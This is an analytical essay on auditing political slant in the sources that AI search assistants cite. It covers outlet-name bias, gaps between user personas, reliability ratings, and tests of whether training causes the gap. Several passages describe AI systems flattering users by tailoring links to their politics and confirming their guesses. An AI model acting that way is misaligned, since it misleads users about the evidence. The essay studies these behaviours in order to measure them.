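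Dai and colleagues repeated the test with the outlets' names removed, and then with the two names swapped. A preference for left-leaning content should survive both changes, whereas a preference for certain outlets should shrink when the names are removed and change when an article carries the other outlet's name. The results supported the explanation that the models favored outlets they recognized as left-leaning, rather than left-leaning text.

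*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with twelve models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and several small open-weight models. The researchers showed a model two news stories with the same meaning, attached a different outlet's name to each, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences among outlets, and models with strong preferences tended to rank them in a similar order. The researchers suggest this is because the models learned from much of the same web text.

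They then moved to real stories from AllSides, which presents a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same event. The outlets' names again largely drove the models' choices. The models' stated outlet preferences did not reliably predict which stories they would pick, so an auditor cannot replace the experiment with a questionnaire.

A model may prefer an outlet's name because of the outlet's reputation for accuracy rather than its politics. Media Bias/Fact Check, for example, rates the New York Times above Fox News for factual reporting, so such a model could appear to favour the left. Khan and colleagues also attribute the leftward skew to greater trust in particular sources. A researcher could separate the two explanations by pairing outlets with equal reliability ratings and opposite slants. If the lean disappeared, reputation would be the more likely cause.

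Instructions do not easily remove the slant. Khan and colleagues told models to disregard the source and found little change. When Dai and colleagues added simple instructions against bias, the slant grew.

*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) is weaker evidence in the same direction. Its researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a list of ten outlets to use as sources. ChatGPT and Claude named the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN most often, and rarely named the Washington Examiner, the New York Post or Fox News. However, 62.5% of Claude's sources and 99.4% of Gemini's were not on the list, so Gemini's results provide almost no evidence about its preferences among the ten.

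Generation alone probably cannot account for the slant of live citations. In Yang's data from spring 2025, OpenAI's models cited almost 50 left-leaning outlets for every right-leaning one. In the other study, GPT-4o cited left-leaning articles only about 20% more often than right-leaning ones when given one of each. To reach 50 to 1 with that preference, it would have needed to receive about 40 left-leaning pages for every right-leaning page. Even with the nine-to-one preference in the imaginary example, it would have needed more than five. These numbers are rough because the two studies used different questions and slant scales, but they suggest that much of the imbalance was already present in the pages the models received.

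### Where a persona gap arises

Baseline results do not carry over to the persona gap, because the gap requires something in the system to change with the user. Published experiments appear to have shown such a change in citations only at the generation step, in Hagar's test with fixed articles. The results on outlet names suggest how this could happen, since Khan and colleagues found that models' preferences change with the context. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health and 19% of the time if they were about computer vision. The effect was weaker for news outlets, and the researchers varied the subject, not the reader. But a model that treats the user's party as part of the context could similarly rank Fox News higher for a Republican.

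There seems to be no comparable measurement for the other two steps. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* shows how partisan wording affects retrieval, but not whether an assistant would write such a query for a partisan user. No study found so far gives a model the user's politics only while it writes its searches and then scores the slant of the pages returned.

Princeton CITP's midterm audits tested the whole system at once. After the election, ChatGPT told participants which candidate had better matched their priorities in 34 of 616 answers, compared with two of 576 before it. Half of the 34 came with memory on and half with memory off, so ChatGPT's memory of the user does not seem to have caused the change. Over the same period, ChatGPT stopped citing Democracy Works, and the share of answers citing Ballotpedia fell from 38% to 10%.

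So no one has yet measured how much of a live system's persona gap comes from query writing, retrieval or generation. Hagar's result shows only that generation can contribute to the gap.

Miyazaki and Thompson's design could supply much of this missing evidence with one addition. If each question were asked by both a persona who usually votes Democratic and one who usually votes Republican, the researchers could use their records to check whether the searches differed between personas and measure how much the slant of the pages and citations differed. Five answers per persona for each of the 35 races would require 350 answers per model per day. Under the assumptions in the earlier sample-size example, one day would be enough to detect an overall gap of about 0.09, and all 18 days would be enough to detect one of about 0.05. The result would apply only to questions about Senate races. To measure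 how much each step contributes to the gap, the researchers would also have to replay each persona's searches for the other.

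## What a difference between personas does and does not show

Suppose an audit finds that an AI search system's links are 0.15 further right for a conservative persona than for a placebo persona, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. The system has tailored its links, but slant scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it has served the user badly.

### Flattery, persuasion or obedience

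One can argue that the gap is flattery even if none of the links are bad. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in which evidence people see, and tests the idea with a puzzle whose hidden rule was that every number is even. Someone who suspects "multiples of four" and sees only 8, 12 and 16 will grow more confident, although every example fits the real rule. Of the participants who received random even numbers, 29.5% discovered the rule, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved just like one that the researchers had told to confirm the user's guess.

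Links could work the same way. A conservative who asks whether immigration lowers wages might receive five accurate articles about workers who lost out and none about studies that found little effect, and reading them all would only make her more confident that it does.

But sycophantic conversations don't always push people further towards their own side. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary assistant flattered participants and raised points that supported their existing leanings, yet their decisions became less polarized than those of a control group. Both experiments measured the effect of chatting. Links may well have a weaker effect, since many users never open them.

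The case for tailoring is that a correction can only help people who trust it. *Processing political misinformation* argues that, for corrections, a source's perceived trustworthiness matters more than its expertise. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, such as the belief that immigration and domestic jobs are zero-sum. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version of this warning cut the persuasive effect by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. These participants also wrote more and argued more. A conservative who sees only links to NPR and the Guardian might become suspicious even without a warning.

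Experiments on the source of a correction support only part of this argument. In *Correcting campaign misinformation*, Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,841 people during the 2017 British election. Three groups read the same fact-check of a claim about immigration and the National Health Service, credited to the Guardian, the Daily Telegraph or an independent fact-checker. All three versions corrected beliefs by 0.19 to 0.30 points on a five-point scale, with no significant differences between them. People who had voted to leave the European Union resisted the Guardian version but accepted the other two. The effects had disappeared for every source by the follow-up survey.

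*Source Matters?* (Wang and Feldman, 2025) found a similar asymmetry in corrections on Twitter. Uncongenial sources made corrections less effective, especially among Democrats, but congenial sources did not make them more effective. Most respondents paid little attention to the source. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), an experiment with 216 people, found that even an openly partisan source does not necessarily backfire.

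Tulane University's *Study finds neutral fact-checking doesn't convince voters to abandon ‘fake news’* reports a larger source effect. Fact-checking organizations failed to change either party's false beliefs about election fraud, but correct information credited to Breitbart, a right-wing site, succeeded. Breitbart was the most persuasive source for both Democrats and Republicans, so agreement with a source's politics can't fully explain the result. Perhaps people are most likely to believe an outlet when it reports something unwelcome to its own side.

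These experiments support avoiding outlets the user distrusts more than they support supplying outlets from her own side. A system could avoid distrusted outlets by citing Reuters and official statistics to everyone, which would produce a persona gap of zero. A developer who defends a large gap as useful should be able to show that the tailored links correct more misconceptions than neutral links do.

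A system might also tailor its links because it takes the user's politics as a hint about what she wants. This can be reasonable, since people are entitled to choose their newspapers. In Hagar's experiment, a memory stating that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points, and few people would object to that. Tailoring is harder to defend when there is less evidence of what the user wants. "I'm a conservative" names no source, and a user who only gives an opinion about guns hasn't asked for conservative sources, even if the system infers that she is conservative.

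The type of request matters too. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's endorsement of a claim moves with the user's apparent belief. Models moved much further when the prompt assigned a task than when it asked a question. GLM-5.2 scored 70 on tasks and 28 on questions, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19 and 1. A user who wants help with a speech may well want it to express her own view, while one who asks whether immigration lowers wages has asked for a fact.

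Developers' statements on political neutrality don't settle what a difference between personas shows. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on the Free Systems site, OpenAI's study of its own models in late 2025 defined five kinds of political bias, and Anthropic's study set a goal of "even-handedness". Both studies raised the point that users bring ideology into their prompts and may expect the answer to mirror it. Timoneda notes that developers' evaluations tend to vary the slant of the prompt rather than the user. A system could therefore do well on such an evaluation and still have a large persona gap.

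Users seem to want less tailoring than one might expect. The Free Systems essay reports a survey in which Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to unslanted answers. They rated text, though, and might feel differently about links.

### Why a shift to the right usually lowers measured reliability

Right-leaning American outlets receive lower reliability ratings on average, so a system that shifts its links to the right will usually lower their reliability score as well. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) provides pooled ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 that show roughly how large the difference is.

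| Left-leaning outlet | Reliability | Right-leaning outlet | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.86 | Fox News | 0.53 |
| HuffPost | 0.72 | Daily Caller | 0.47 |
| MSNBC | 0.59 | Breitbart | 0.30 |
| Daily Kos | 0.41 | Newsmax | 0.29 |

Replacing a New York Times link with a Fox News link lowers the score by 0.33. Replacing MSNBC with Fox News lowers it by only 0.06, and replacing Daily Kos with Fox News raises it by 0.12. A shift to the left can also lower the score, as when a system gives liberals HuffPost instead of Reuters and the score falls by 0.28 from 1.00.

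*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) found the same pattern in more than 10 million posts on seven social media platforms. Platforms where the news leaned further right had lower average news quality (correlation −0.93). That correlation is based on only seven platform averages, so it probably overstates how well a single outlet's slant predicts its reliability.

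Critics reply that the raters are biased. The Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias* reports an analysis by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, in which left-leaning outlets averaged 91 out of 100 on NewsGuard's scale and right-leaning ones averaged 66. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six who donated to Republicans. The donations are a fair reason to check the ratings, but the 25-point difference is consistent with both biased raters and real differences between the outlets.

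Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025) summarizes a study of NewsGuard's ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. The researchers found no evidence that NewsGuard selects or scores outlets with a bias against conservatives. They attribute the low American scores largely to small partisan sites that lack the editorial practices and transparency NewsGuard's criteria reward. This explanation is plausible, but a critic could still object to the criteria.

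Tests with politically balanced raters are a more direct answer to the critics. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election and half a pro-Biden one. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople separately rated 60 news sites. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reports that small balanced crowds tended to agree with fact-checkers about 207 individual articles.

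Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, relied on Community Notes instead of professional raters. Community Notes is a feature of the social network X that flags a post when users with diverse views agree that it is misleading. It flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

Bias among professional raters is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. But two of these studies concern what people share, which is little evidence about whether Fox News should score 0.53 or 0.63. Lin and colleagues also caution that a bias common to all their sources would remain after pooling. An auditor who expects a dispute can ask a balanced panel to rate a sample of the cited articles with the outlets' names removed.

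### Reading the two scores together

An auditor should compare each persona with the placebo on both slant and reliability. The table gives invented changes for a conservative persona. Slant is on a scale from −1 to +1, and reliability is on a scale from 0 to 1. For a liberal persona, the signs in the slant column would be reversed.

| Links compared with the placebo's | Slant | Reliability | Reading |
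|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial and equally reliable | +0.15 | 0.00 | Useful adaptation is possible, but so is one-sided selection |
| Congenial and less reliable | +0.15 | −0.12 | The user gets familiar outlets at the cost of quality |
| Uncongenial | −0.15 | Up or down | Flattery is unlikely; check the search terms |
| Unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 | No tailoring on average; compare the lists themselves |

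A claim that two personas receive equally reliable sources needs an equivalence test. Measuring reliability alone is also not enough. If a conservative persona receives more links to the New York Times and fewer to Fox News, the reliability score rises, and an auditor who looked only at that score would report an improvement and miss that the system treats conservatives differently.

When links are congenial and less reliable, the next thing to check is what else the system could have cited. Suppose the placebo's answer cites the New York Times, and the search for the conservative persona also returned pages from Fox News and Breitbart. Citing Fox News instead of the Times lowers reliability by 0.33, while citing Breitbart lowers it by 0.56. The system could have avoided the extra 0.23 loss and still cited a right-leaning outlet.

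Hagar's results suggest that one of the two scores can change without the other. The Republican memory and a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media both moved citations to the right. He reports that the distrust memory also raised citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points, but he does not report such an increase for the Republican memory. The increase varied a lot between models.

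The average score is a safer measure of reliability than the share of links below a cut-off. Lin and colleagues show that 80% of the websites on one expert list would fall below a threshold of 0.60, compared with 29% on another. Complexity Science Hub also recommends using NewsGuard's points rather than dividing sites into trustworthy and untrustworthy, because sites near the line switch categories as ratings are updated.

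### Does the page support the claim?

A link to a reliable newspaper is no use if the article is about something else. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes an extreme example from 2025, in which Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network, cited the same handful of conservative outlets for every question. When the researchers asked about public funding for broadcasters, only one of the cited articles was about public broadcasting. Others covered the Chinese Communist Party and Trump at the United Nations. Yet the chatbot's answers placed it left of centre on two political quizzes, so its sources must have had little influence on its text.

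Brookings did not vary the user, but a persona could produce the same effect. To test for it, the auditor pairs each cited sentence with its page and asks raters whether the page supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all. She then compares the results across personas. If pages fully support 90% of the sentences for the liberal persona and 75% for the conservative persona, the conservative persona has received worse evidence, even if both sets of outlets have the same reliability score.

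The raters should not see the persona or the outlet's name. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reviews experiments in which both people and AI systems judged identical claims differently depending on the speaker. In one, a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the researchers attributed the statement to "a person from China". An AI rater that sees "Breitbart" above an article could similarly let the outlet's name affect its rating.

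The auditor can strengthen the test by swapping the cited pages. The auditor takes a sentence from the liberal's answer, such as "Most studies find a small effect on average wages", and checks whether the page cited to the conservative on the same point also supports it. If it does, the system has given the two users different sources for the same claim, which is what a defender of useful adaptation has in mind. If the conservative's page supports only a different claim, the two users have received different evidence.

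A perfect score doesn't rule out flattery, because every cited page can support the sentence that cites it while the answer leaves out findings the user would dislike. To check for omissions, the auditor can list the main findings on each question in advance and count how many appear in each persona's answer.

### Why an audit cannot identify the cause in training

The cause of a gap may matter legally as well as scientifically. The New Republic reports that in 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may count as consumer fraud. A company can produce a persona gap without having such an objective, though the gap could look like evidence of one.

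Training on human approval ratings is an obvious possible cause of a gap between personas, because it can reward sycophantic answers, as Timoneda explains. Yang's null result on users' choices does not rule this out, because he could not separate liberals from conservatives. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that instruction-following could also produce a gap, if the model takes "I'm a conservative" as a request.

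A gap could also begin in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Conservatives in that text often quote Fox News and liberals often quote NPR, so a model may continue the pattern. Two studies of models' general preferences among news sources help explain baseline slant more than the persona gap. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (2026) compared three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets with those of experts and the public. The models' ratings closely matched the experts' and, for American outlets, were closer to centre-left opinion than to that of other political groups. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) found that a news source's trustworthiness affected models' praise and criticism more than its ideology did.

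Finally, a difference between personas may come from the product rather than the model. A memory feature can insert the user's party into the prompt, and a company can restrict the sources. Truth Search runs on Perplexity's technology, and Brookings found that its owner seemed to have significantly changed only the choice of sources. An auditor who tested only Truth Search might have attributed the effect of that product setting to the model's training.

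Researchers can narrow down the cause of a persona gap with models whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. They would give the same personas and frozen pages to versions from before and after preference training, the stage that uses approval ratings. Suppose the persona gap rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Preference training can also make a model more responsive to prompts in general, so the rise alone would not show that the ratings taught the model to flatter. As a control, researchers can openly ask both versions for conservative or liberal sources. If the effect of that request also triples, from 0.30 to 0.90, general responsiveness is enough to explain the larger gap. If the effect was 0.90 both before and after, the training specifically increased the response to the user's identity.

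A more direct test uses the reward model, a program that developers train to predict human ratings and then use to train the language model. The researcher writes one answer about wages and finds a Fox News article and an NPR article that both support it by reporting the same government study. She changes only the link and the persona, then calculates

reward for congenial links = (Fox − NPR, for the right-wing persona) − (Fox − NPR, for the left-wing persona)

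where Fox and NPR stand for the reward model's scores for the answer with each link. If the scores are 1.2 and 1.0 for the right-wing persona, and 0.9 and 1.3 for the left-wing one, the result is 0.2 − (−0.4), or 0.6. A positive number means that training with this reward model would encourage the language model to tailor its links. An outlet's general reputation cancels out, because it affects both personas' scores equally. Companies seldom release the reward models behind their commercial systems, so in most cases only their own staff could run this test.
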